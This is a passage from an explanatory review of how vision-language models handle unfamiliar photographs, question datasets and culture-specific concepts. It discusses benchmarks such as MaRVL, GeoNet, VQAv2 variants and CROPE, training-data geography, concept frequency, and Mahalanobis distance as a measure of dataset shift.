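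More pretraining data didn't solve the problem at the time. Some of the models had been pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures or on CLIP's 400 million captioned ones. After fine-tuning on US photographs, they still did worse on Asian photographs than the same models fine-tuned on Asian photographs. None of the eight methods tested for adapting a model with unlabelled photographs from the new region beat plain training on US photographs.

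### Moving between question-answering datasets

Datasets can differ in their photographs without any deliberate change of place, but their questions usually differ too. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, trained ViLBERT and a newer model, ALBEF, on each of four English datasets and tested them on all four:

- VQAv2 is the most commonly used dataset for questions about pictures.
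- Visual Genome has questions about whole pictures or parts of them, but no yes-or-no questions.
- GQA has questions generated from templates, many of them requiring several steps of reasoning. Its photographs come from Visual Genome.
- VizWiz has photographs and spoken questions from people with visual impairments. Many pictures are blurred or badly lit, and 28% of the questions have no answer.

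The table shows the accuracy of an ALBEF version that writes its own answers.

| Trained on | VQAv2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 72.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 47.1% |

On every test, the model trained on the same dataset did best, and the others scored 5.4 to 41.4 points lower. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models mostly learn to solve a particular benchmark rather than the general task of answering questions about pictures.

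On GQA, training on Visual Genome's questions gave a score 40.6 points lower than training on GQA's own. Unfamiliar photographs can't explain much of this difference, because both datasets take their photographs from the same collection. Much of the loss came from answers that were missing or rare in training, such as "yes" and "no". On GQA questions whose answers were common in both datasets, the difference was 18.4 points, which probably comes mainly from the questions' wording and the reasoning they require. For example, VQAv2's questions about chairs mostly ask what someone is sitting on, while GQA's ask what kind of furniture something is. A ViLBERT model trained on VQAv2 answered 48% of VQAv2's "chair" questions correctly, but only 38% of GQA's.

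A change in how often each answer occurs can lower accuracy as much as a new source of photographs can. VQA-CP rearranges the items of VQAv2 so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. ALBEF's accuracy fell from 72.1% on VQAv2 to 49.6% on VQA-CP, although the photographs come from the same source.

The images probably matter more in VizWiz than in the other tests, because of blur and poor lighting. However, Agrawal and colleagues analysed only differences in the answers and left the effect of the images to later work.

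The scoring made some of these losses look larger than they were. The standard programs compare a model's answer with a short list of reference answers, word for word. They marked "kite" wrong when the reference was "kites", and "table" wrong when it was "on table". A model learns the expected form from its own training dataset, so it is more likely to lose marks this way on a different dataset.

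To measure the effect, the team asked five people to judge each of ViLBERT's answers to a sample of questions, and counted an answer as right if at least four accepted it. Accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points, and on most tests it rose more for models trained on another dataset. This reduced the losses from switching datasets but didn't eliminate them, so some of the apparent failure to generalise came from not matching the preferred wording. People's judgements were also noisy, with a three-to-two split on 32% of the questions.

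MaRVL's answers are only "true" or "false", so a model can't be marked wrong for using a different word from the reference answer. That could easily happen in an open-ended test of photographs from several countries, for instance if a model answered "eggplant" and the reference was "brinjal".

### Where training photographs come from

Whether a photograph of an Indian kitchen is unfamiliar to a model depends on the images it was trained on, and large web collections rarely record where a picture was taken. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used captions to estimate where the pictures came from in three collections used to train vision-language models: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. CC12M is a larger relative of the collection used to train ViLBERT.

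The team chose 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, beaches and flags, and sampled up to a million captions mentioning each. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted any place name from the caption. Because a name like "Cambridge" could refer to a place in England or the United States, a program looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places, and Gemini used them to decide on the country. A classifier trained on human judgements then removed pictures that didn't show the thing mentioned. On 5,000 captions labelled by the researchers, 91% of the countries the method identified were right, and it found 93% of the countries it should have identified.

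The table shows the continents' shares of the captions that name a place, averaged over the 20 things.

| Continent | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 33.6% | 36.9% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| South America | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together account for 48%. A country's share correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.81 to 0.84) and only weakly with its population.

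Captions in different languages come with photographs from different places. In the multilingual part of Re-LAION, South America accounts for 26.4% of the images with Spanish captions, while Asia accounts for 70.4% of those with Japanese captions and 92.6% of those with Hindi captions. Language and image source are therefore linked in training data as well as in tests. Adding original Hindi captions to a model's training data would also add photographs mostly from Asia, whereas machine-translating existing English captions into Hindi, as UC2 did for Chinese, would add the language without new photographs.

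These shares leave out more than half of the data, because 55% to 58% of the English captions name no place. In Re-LAION2B-en, that proportion ranges from 20% for flags to 83% for kitchens. People may be more likely to name the place when a photograph shows a tourist sight or a house for sale, so the shares are least certain for ordinary interiors.

The number of photographs is also only a rough guide to how well they cover a country. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION2B-en, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, views and bridges. A Norwegian kitchen could therefore still be unfamiliar to a model trained on many photographs of Norway. Across countries, the correlation between number and variety averaged 0.54.

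### Newer models on photographs from around the world

Newer models recognise everyday things much better, but some of the older gaps persist. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a family of models that match pictures with text in many languages. The largest was 95.7% accurate on GeoDE, a set of object photographs from different parts of the world, without training on that set. With an average this high, a large gap between regions is unlikely unless one of them has very few pictures.

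On Dollar Street, which shows household items from homes at different income levels, the same model reached only 57.2%. For two of the larger SigLIP 2 models, accuracy still differed by 28 to 29 points between the income levels with the highest and lowest scores, only slightly less than for the previous generation.

Better models don't seem to be closing this gap. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar data, compared models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures from four regions. The better models scored higher for every income group but gained more points on pictures from richer homes. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) had to correct mislabelled pictures and find accurate names for objects specific to one culture.

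Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, studied where models make mistakes by testing "decision models", which assign a probability to each possible label instead of writing an answer, on 17,798 geotagged photographs with 100 labels. Four openly available models built on recent Qwen and Gemma models were 62.8% to 64.4% accurate, compared with 50.1% for an older classifier trained specifically on this kind of photograph.

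The team then measured whether the errors cluster on the map. Their score measures how unlikely the pattern of right and wrong answers around a set of points would be if the errors were random. They subtract the score they get after shuffling the answers among the photographs, so zero means no clustering, regardless of how many errors a model makes.

| Model | Accuracy | Clustering of errors |
|---|---|---|
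| Older trained classifier | 50.1% | 5.9 |
| Qwen and Gemma before adaptation | 59.9–62.0% | 15.4–17.1 |
| The four decision models | 62.8–64.4% | 19.5–28.2 |

The decision models' errors were three to five times as clustered as the older classifier's by this measure. Wongso and colleagues suggest that uneven coverage in web training data may be the reason. But some labels belong to particular places, such as "alcatraz", the prison island in San Francisco Bay. A model that often missed that label would make clustered errors even if it handled ordinary photographs equally well everywhere. Most of the photographs also come from the United States, so the result provides little evidence about differences between continents.

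The pattern differed for other kinds of pictures. The decision models' errors were less clustered than the older classifier's on one set of photographs of plants and animals, and more clustered on another.

These tests show that accuracy still depends on where a picture was taken and in what sort of home. Because none of them balances the categories as GeoNet did, they don't show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from appearance.

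### How the choice of images moves scores

Scores can change even if the photographs come from the same places and a team tries to follow the same rules. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored lower on it than on the original test set.

In another example, GeoNet's object part first had 700 categories, but the team later removed 100 with unclear meanings, such as "prey", "flash" and "fancy dress". This raised the US-trained model's accuracy on American photographs from 46.6% to 56.4%, a change half as large as the drop from American to Asian photographs. In both versions, accuracy was about a third lower on Asian photographs than on American ones, so the comparison between regions was much more stable than the scores.

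Ordinary differences in how photographs are selected could therefore produce a gap as large as the 10 points between NLVR2 and MaRVL's items in English. The GeoNet figures are another reason to test models on familiar things in photographs chosen by MaRVL's rules, though they don't show that selection caused the gap.

A gap between two sets of images can also disappear as models improve. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared 100 random photographs from COCO with 100 film frames that their assistants picked for complicated social behaviour. In one frame, a boy laughs and yelps as a nurse gives him an injection. Nine models described each picture in a sentence, and the researchers measured how close in meaning each description was to the best of 20 written by people.

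Four models from 2017 to 2022 did much worse on the film frames than on the COCO photographs. Five later models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, did about equally well on both and came close to the best human descriptions. They also did well on 100 unpublished pictures, so having seen the films in training doesn't explain the result.

Gemini and GPT models produced the similarity scores, and they might favour descriptions written by models from the same families. Murlidaran and Eckstein checked the scores against human ratings, but only for descriptions by three of the older models. With 100 pictures in each set, they could also have missed a small remaining gap, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the gap they found for the older models.

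## Tests of whether models know the concept

A model that misjudges a statement about jallikattu may never have learned what jallikattu is. It may know the contest from text but not recognise it in a photograph, or it may recognise the scene but miscount the players. Changing the language or the photographs doesn't show which of these caused the error.

To find out why a model fails a task, a researcher can ask it about the concept in words, ask it to name the concept from a picture, and then set the task again with the concept explained. Some recent tests include two of these checks. *Tanawpamana* (2026), for example, tests whether models can identify Philippine heritage sites and, separately, whether they know facts about them. A model can do either only if it could have learned the concept from its training data.

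### How often a concept appears in training data

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in large collections of captioned pictures. The concepts came from 27 tests and ranged from ImageNet's objects to activities such as brushing teeth.

The team first indexed the words in every caption and looked up the captions containing a concept's name. A tagging program then searched the pictures for the same concepts. An example counted only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture, because many captions don't describe their pictures. In 5% to 36% of the examples, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

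The team then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time the frequency was multiplied by the same factor, which one can write as

A = a + b · log₁₀ f,

where f is the number of matching examples and b is the gain from ten times as many.

With invented values of 10 points for both a and b, a concept with 100 examples gets 30% accuracy, one with 1,000 gets 40%, and one with a million gets 70%. Adding 9,900 examples raises accuracy by 20 points for the concept that had 100, but by only about 0.04 points for the concept that had a million.

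Models might do well on frequent concepts only because their training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million examples, removed the 50 million most similar to the tests, and analysed a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower, but it still did better on concepts that were more frequent in the training data. The same was true of models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions.

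The team also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. More data also seems to help with rare concepts. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that performance levelled off at 100 billion examples on many common Western-centred tests but still improved substantially on tests of cultural diversity. They also warn that filtering web data for quality can reduce its cultural diversity.

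The correlation between frequency and accuracy is based on averages over many concepts, so it predicts little about any single one. The study did not test whether adding pictures of a concept to the training data raises accuracy on it. Rare concepts may also be hard for other reasons, as with the wormsnake, which looks like many other snakes. Differences in frequency also left most of GeoNet's regional gap unexplained.

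The counts are also least reliable for the kind of concept that makes MaRVL unusual, such as jallikattu. The tagging program can only count concepts it recognises, and it may miss jallikattu for the same reason the tested model might. A search for English names would miss pictures with Tamil captions.

### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

A photograph can be unusual even if a model has seen everything in it many times. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly two words go together in training captions by their pointwise mutual information,

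PMI = log [p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) p(c₂))].

This compares how often the words appear together to how often they would if they were unrelated, so a pair of common words can still have a low value.

They generated 200,000 pictures, each combining an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy at naming the ImageNet object was 14 percentage points lower in the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than in the 5% with the highest. The image generator may have drawn odd combinations less clearly, but there was also a 10-point gap between low and high PMI when they pasted a small picture of another object into ordinary ImageNet photographs.

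The effect carried over to LLaVA, a question-answering model built on CLIP. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when the things in a question often occur together, whatever the right answer was. A similar tendency would lower a model's score on MaRVL, where each statement is false for half of its pairs of photographs.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. Their CLIP models found photographs with new combinations of objects about as well as photographs with familiar ones. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies in the pretraining data predicted success. If one object appears 100 times and another a million times, that mean is 10,000, so a rare object greatly lowers the predicted performance.

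Two features of Wiedemer and colleagues' method help reconcile the results. They counted a combination as new if its full set of objects had never appeared together, so each pair in a photograph of three objects could still be familiar. On their main measure, a model also succeeded if the right photograph was among its first ten choices, a more forgiving standard than naming an object at the first attempt.

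Familiarity can also raise a model's score without improving its grasp of what is happening. *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (Guo and Wray, 2026) studied a model that matches descriptions with first-person videos. The model did better on actions that were common in its training data. For these actions, it preferred the right object more strongly ("cut onion" over "cut tomato"), but its preference for the right verb ("cut onion" over "wash onion") was slightly weaker. By analogy, a model could pick out the bull and the players in a jallikattu photograph because it has seen many bulls and crowds, without understanding that the players are trying to tame the bull.

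### Knowing a concept by name and recognising it

A concept's frequency shows only whether a model had the chance to learn it. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) used 3,216 pictures to test what models had learned about 1,090 culture-specific concepts, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument played at weddings in southern India.

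Each model had to describe the concept from its name alone and then name it from a picture. It also had to answer factual questions in two forms. One used the concept's name, and the other showed a picture and replaced the name with a phrase such as "this wind instrument". The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | Describe from name | Name from picture | Facts, with name | Facts, with picture |
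|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 60.9 | 25.7 | 38.9 | 20.1 |

The first two columns make the problem look larger than it is. Describing a nadaswaram from its name takes only a short definition, but naming one from a picture requires producing a rare word, which many people who know roughly what a nadaswaram is couldn't do. The factual questions allow a fairer comparison because the answer is the same in both forms. Every model still lost points on them when it had to get the concept from a picture. GPT-5.2 lost the most, 27.5 points, but this loss is probably exaggerated because the researchers had removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture.

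The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 21 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version at describing concepts, but less than 2 points higher at recognising and naming them. A bigger language model can evidently learn about an instrument from text without learning what it looks like.

Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that textual knowledge and visual recognition are "largely decoupled", because the correlation between them was weak (0.16 to 0.37). This is a little too strong, since in their breakdown GPT-5.2 recognised 41.0% of the concepts it could describe but only 18.8% of those it couldn't. Its correlation was only 0.18 partly because it could describe nine out of ten concepts, leaving few it couldn't describe for comparison. If it had been able to describe only half of them, the same 22-point difference would have given a correlation of about 0.3.

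The team then tried to repair the failures with knowledge editing, which changes a model so that it gives a new answer to one question. They took pictures that a model had misnamed and taught it the right names. Nearly every method worked on the pictures used for editing, but some taught the model little about the concept. After editing with GRACE, Qwen3-VL 8B named all of those pictures correctly but only 6.4% of other pictures of the same concepts. It had memorised the pictures, so a test of recognition needs at least one picture that the model hasn't just learned from.

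MEND, another editing method, did much better on new pictures (85.9%), but the edited model correctly answered only 13.8% of the factual questions about the concepts it had learned to name. In a sample of answers from three models, editing left most unchanged, and corrections were about as common as new mistakes. The models presumably never knew some of these facts, but learning to name a picture also didn't let them reliably recall what they did know about the named concept.

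### Explaining the concept in the prompt

If a model fails because it never learned a concept, a good explanation should help. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this on concepts from MaRVL and a follow-up dataset. For each of the five languages, it started with the 40 concepts whose Wikipedia pages exist in the fewest languages. "Cat" has a page in 267 languages, while the thavil, a South Indian drum, has one in 11. The test has 1,060 yes-or-no questions in English, each asking whether a picture shows a given concept.

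The table compares CROPE with POPE, a similar test about common objects. The F1 score balances wrong "yes" answers against missed ones.

| Model | F1, common objects (POPE) | F1, culture-specific concepts (CROPE) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 85.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.9 | 74.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 62.3 |

All these models are now old, but GPT-4o already did as well on the culture-specific concepts as on the common ones. The other models lost accuracy partly because the questions were designed to be hard, and not only because the concepts were unfamiliar. Nikandrou and colleagues asked about things similar to the one pictured, such as a tambourine when the picture showed a thavil, and favoured alternatives that the model PaliGemma was likely to get wrong. CROPE is therefore partly adversarial by construction, unlike MaRVL.

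The researchers then added a Wikipedia summary of the concept, a captioned Wikipedia picture of it, or both. Few of the open models improved with any of these, and the best result with an explanation was below the best without one. With the summary, the models said "yes" more often, including when the correct answer was "no".

An easier version of the test helps to explain this. When the wrong alternative came from another category, such as a drink instead of a drum, the summary helped most models or did little harm. They could use the summary to identify the right category but not to distinguish between items within it, such as two kinds of drum.

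The explanations contained enough information for people. Participants who mostly didn't know the concepts reached an F1 of 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with the picture and 80.9 with both, so the combination helped more than either part alone. The study had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show how much participants gained over guessing from the name.

This limits what one can learn by explaining a concept to the model. If the score rises, missing knowledge was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, the model may have known the concept already or may be unable to use the explanation. The explanation also must not contain the answer, which the captions in M4-RAG did.

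*Beyond Words Alone* (2026) took the opposite approach and supplied what a model should have seen. It concerns translations that depend on a picture, for example to settle what a phrase means. Replacing the picture with a caption whose facts people had checked raised the average score of four model set-ups only from 2.16 to 2.20, so failure to see the relevant facts explained little of the difficulty. Even with the caption, items that depended on both the picture and the text scored lower (2.04) than items that depended on the picture (2.32), though the two groups weren't closely matched.

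### Whether a picture adds evidence or gives the answer away

In the nadaswaram questions, replacing a name with a picture made every model worse. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the reverse for most of the models they tested in *BLEnD-Vis*. Their test has 21,782 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, each in three versions. For example, the original version of one question asks for the most popular summer sport in Ethiopia, and the answer is running. The rephrased version asks in which country running is the most popular summer sport. The picture version replaces "running" with "this sport" and shows an image of running.

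| Model | Original text | Rephrased text | With picture | Right in both rephrased text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.56% | 63.36% | 92.01% | 60.83% |
| Kimi-VL 2.8B | 57.13% | 52.22% | 83.21% | 48.51% |
| PaliGemma2 10B | 54.26% | 52.64% | 54.35% | 37.18% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 50.76% | 49.43% | 45.95% | 24.89% |
| Mean of 12 models | 53.97% | 52.03% | 69.82% | 42.19% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On average, models answered about 10% of the questions correctly only with the rephrased text and about 28% only with the picture, so they gained far more correct answers from the picture than they lost.

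Tan and colleagues suggest that the pictures contain cultural clues that the text lacks. This is probably true, but those clues can give away the answer, because the questions ask for a country and the image generator's prompts named that country. For a chess question whose answer was Greece, the generator had to make a photo of chess in Greece. Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose North Korea when it read the word "chess" and Greece when it saw the picture. A chessboard looks the same in both countries, so the model may have used something in the background.

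Such clues give the answer away if the test is meant to measure whether a model knows where a sport or dish is popular, and 69.82% is then too high an estimate of that knowledge. The clues are appropriate if the aim is to see whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken.

Tan and colleagues compared their images with real photographs, using 100 questions and three models. Average accuracy was 76.33% with real photographs, 74.67% with the benchmark's images and 55.00% with images from an older generator. The models can therefore use the benchmark's images about as easily as real ones. But a real photograph of chess in Greece can have a Greek background too, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the background gives away the answer. A better check would show the same sport without a recognisable setting, or in the setting of one of the wrong answers, and see whether the models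 base their answers on the sport or the background.

Some of the errors had little to do with culture. After training on rephrased text questions, PaliGemma2's accuracy on the picture version rose from 52.7% to 92.6%. The training and test questions came from different templates, so the model can't have learned most of the tested facts from the training. It probably learned how to handle this type of question, so many of its earlier mistakes came from not knowing how to do the task.

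A question's wording can also provide clues to the answer. *CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to name a concept in a picture, answer a question about its background, and choose how to act in a scene involving it. Models did better on the scenes than on naming, even though the scenes were also meant to require recognizing the concept. The scene descriptions and answer options probably let models answer some questions without recognizing it. The three types of question therefore can't be treated as successive steps in which each drop in score measures one more ability.

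### When the label is wrong

A model can also lose marks for recognising an object correctly. In Dollar Street, a collection of household pictures, a straw mat may be labelled "bed" and a clay pot "refrigerator". The *Culture Affordance Atlas* used GPT-4o to compare the pictures with their labels, and estimated that an average of 38% of the pictures under a label showed an object that didn't match it.

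The Atlas team replaced each label with a description of what the object does. "Bed" became "an object that provides a place to sleep", which fits a straw mat as well as a mattress. They then had CLIP search for pictures matching each description and measured recall, the share of the correct pictures that it found. The gap in recall between high- and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP 2.

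Part of the income gap therefore came from names that suited richer homes better. But overall recall also fell, so the smaller gap isn't purely an improvement for poorer homes. Descriptions of function also caused mistakes. A search for an object that cleans dishes returned pictures of dishes, presumably because CLIP gave more weight to the noun than to the rest of the sentence.

Prompts that combined the name with the function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. Recall rose markedly for lower-income homes and fell slightly for higher-income ones. CLIP's match scores, which had risen with income when prompts gave only the name, became almost equal across income levels.

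MaRVL's native speakers chose names that fit their photographs, so its original statements should rarely misname what is shown. Translation can introduce a wrong name, as when the Swahili *leso* becomes "handkerchief". A model that then finds nobody wearing a handkerchief in the photograph may have understood both the English and the picture.

### Applying these designs to MaRVL

For each MaRVL concept, a researcher could ask a model to define the concept, then show it a photograph and have it choose the concept's name from a list of similar things. The researcher could then rerun the original items with a short definition added. A model that can't define jallikattu probably never learned it. A model that can define it but picks "rodeo" for the photograph has trouble recognizing it. If a model gets both questions right but still misjudges the statement, the error more likely comes from the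 counting, the comparison of the two pictures or the language.

Another useful test would be to reword statements to leave out the concept. The statement about players in yellow shirts could instead mention people in yellow shirts near a bull, as long as native speakers confirmed that the right answers stayed the same. If a model did equally well with both wordings, not knowing jallikattu was no obstacle. Models may not need to know the concept to judge many MaRVL statements.

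An easier test, which needs no new items, would be to compare accuracy on concepts that have an entry in the English WordNet, such as basketball, with accuracy on the roughly one-fifth that have none, such as the siheyuan. The same annotators supplied both groups of concepts, the same rules applied to the photographs, and the same writers wrote the statements, so the groups differ less in other ways than MaRVL and NLVR2 do. The comparison has to be made within each language, because Tamil has many more concepts without an entry than Swahili does.

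Comparing results on MaRVL items whose concepts are in WordNet with results on those whose concepts are missing would detect only fairly large effects. About 1,200 items should concern missing concepts. If results on items about the same concept have a correlation of 0.1, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a gap of less than 5 points could easily be chance. Swahili has only seven missing concepts, too few for a separate result. WordNet is also a rough guide to familiarity, since it has an entry even for the koto, a Japanese zither. Counting how often each concept appears in a model's training data, including captions in all the relevant languages, would be a better measure and would use all 454 concepts.

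In the 2021 results, models did best on MaRVL's Turkish items after machine translation, followed by Swahili. Models also did better on Turkish and Swahili concepts than on Indonesian, Tamil and Chinese ones in CROPE, whose questions are all in English. CROPE has different questions and no translated statements, so easier statements or better translation can't explain its result. The models were probably more familiar with the Turkish concepts, or with the photographs of them, which may help explain the MaRVL result too.

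## Measuring how far a test set lies from the training data

Asking a model about jallikattu can show whether it knows that one concept, but MaRVL has hundreds of concepts and thousands of photographs. Another approach is to measure how much a whole test set differs from the training data. An encoder is a model that converts each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar items tend to get similar embeddings, so a test set whose embeddings lie far from those of the training data is probably unfamiliar to a model trained on that data.

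Measuring the distance between a test set and the training data requires no correct answers and no specially built test conditions. If distance also predicted lost accuracy, researchers could estimate how badly a model would do on photographs from Tanzania before anyone had written questions about them. So far, distance seems to track lost accuracy fairly well within one kind of shift from the training data, but it is a poor guide across different kinds.

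### The Mahalanobis distance

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance from a test item's embedding to the average training embedding. This ignores the fact that training data vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for that:

S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

Here z is the embedding of a test item and μ is the mean of the training embeddings. Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings, which describes how much each number in an embedding varies and which numbers rise and fall together.

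Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much grass a picture shows and one for how many animals. In the training data, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because most of the animals are in fields. A picture at (1, 1) has more grass and more animals than average, and its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 1.05. A picture at (1, −1) has more grass but fewer animals than average. Its straight-line distance from the mean is the same as the first picture's, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3.16 because that combination is rare in the training data.

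The average squared distance of the training items equals the number of dimensions in the embedding, which is 2 in this example and hundreds or thousands in practice. A raw distance of 35 is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the distances of new items of the same kind as the training data.

The formula also treats the training data as a single cluster. If half the training pictures clustered around (−3, 0) and half around (3, 0), a picture at (0, 0) would resemble none of them but still have a distance of about zero.

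### Ten question-answering datasets

Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) used this distance in *FRAMES-VQA* to compare ten sets of questions about pictures. They fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model from Google, on the 443,752 training questions of VQAv2, then tested it on VQAv2's validation questions and nine other datasets. They classed six of these, all variants of VQAv2, as "near" and the other three, which are separate datasets, as "far".

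The team used the model to compute three embeddings for each item. For the image embedding, they hid the question and averaged the part of the model's final layer that represents the picture. For the question embedding, they hid the picture and averaged the part that represents the question. For the joint embedding, they gave the model both, averaged each part separately and took the mean of the two averages. A dataset's distance is the average distance of its items.

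The table combines the accuracies with the distances reported for the same fine-tuned model in an earlier paper from the same group, *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Class | What is different | Image distance | Question distance | Joint distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Same | Nothing | 27.8 | 38.7 | 34.8 | 86.29% |
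| IV-VQA | Near | Picture lacks an object irrelevant to the answer | 27.2 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 94.43% |
| CV-VQA | Near | Picture lacks a relevant object, so the answer changes | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 69.36% |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Near | Questions have new wording | 27.9 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 78.90% |
| VQA-CP | Near | Answers have a different mix | 27.9 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 86.21% |
| VQA-CE | Near | Common shortcuts give wrong answers | 27.9 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 71.73% |
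| AdVQA | Near | People wrote the questions to make a model fail | 27.7 | 40.7 | 35.0 | 49.82% |
| TextVQA | Far | Questions require reading text in the picture | 28.9 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 42.08% |
| VizWiz | Far | Photographs come from people with visual impairments | 32.9 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 22.92% |
| OK-VQA | Far | Questions require outside knowledge | 28.0 | 48.2 | 40.9 | 48.30% |

The labels "near" and "far" come from how people made the datasets, and the measured distances don't always match them. OK-VQA is labeled "far", but its pictures are about as close to the training pictures as VQAv2's own, which makes sense because both datasets take their photographs from COCO.

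Rewording the questions lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. Accuracy on the three far datasets averaged 37.77%, which is 48.5 points below VQAv2. It was also lower than on the adversarial dataset AdVQA, although the three far datasets were not designed to defeat models. This may mean that unfamiliar data can be harder than adversarial data.

But the far datasets also involve different tasks. A model may answer ordinary questions about a street scene well and still be unable to read a shop sign or recall a fact that isn't in the picture. VizWiz is hard even for a model trained on its own questions; ALBEF scored 47.1% after such training.

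Before it was fine-tuned on VQAv2's training set in this experiment, PaliGemma scored 54.4% on VQAv2 and averaged 20.1% on the far datasets, a gap of 34.3 points. Fine-tuning raised both scores and widened the gap to 48.5 points, but unfamiliarity relative to VQAv2 can't explain the 34.3 points that were there before.

VQA-CP shows that a shift depends on the training data. ALBEF lost 22.5 points on it after training on VQA-CP's own training half, where the usual answers differ from those in the test half. PaliGemma trained on ordinary VQAv2 data and lost less than a tenth of a point. Some of VQA-CP's test questions must have been in PaliGemma's training data, since VQA-CP only rearranges VQAv2 and its test set is larger than VQAv2's validation set. VQA-CP is labelled "answer shift", but there was hardly any shift for PaliGemma, and the distances correctly reflect that.

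### Whether the distances track accuracy

Across the ten datasets, accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with joint distance, −0.74 with image distance and −0.63 with question distance. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that larger shifts lower performance.

Most of the correlation between joint distance and accuracy comes from the contrast between the three far datasets and the rest. Without those three, the correlation in the table is only −0.05, because of two datasets, AdVQA and CV-VQA. Without these two as well, the correlation for the remaining five is −0.97, but five points are very few, and choosing the exceptions after seeing the results makes any pattern look stronger.

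AdVQA and VQA-CP are at almost the same joint distance from the training data, but accuracy on the two differs by 36 points. The encoder's embeddings of AdVQA's pictures and questions are close to those of the training data, and the test set's difficulty comes from how people chose the questions.

CV-VQA has the smallest joint distance of all the test sets, yet accuracy on it was 17 points lower than on VQAv2. Huang and colleagues suggest that its small size or some problem in the dataset may explain this. Size is an unlikely reason, because 4,141 questions are enough for a stable average. Each edited picture has one object fewer than the original, so most of the questions are probably about counting. "How many" questions are short and common, which would put them near the centre of the training data, but models often count badly.

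The team also examined the items with the largest joint distances. Only the question was unusual by itself in 46% of them, only the picture in 10%, and both in 15%. In the remaining 30% or so, neither the picture nor the question passed its threshold. Some of these may be familiar pictures with familiar questions that rarely go together, like the field without animals. The exact shares depend on the thresholds, which were round numbers the team chose.

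A model can also lose more or less accuracy on the same data depending on how it was trained. FTP, one method in the study, keeps a model closer to its state before fine-tuning. PaliGemma fine-tuned with FTP scored 81.77% on VQAv2 and 41.95% on the far datasets, a gap of 39.8 points instead of 48.5.

### A theoretical limit on the loss

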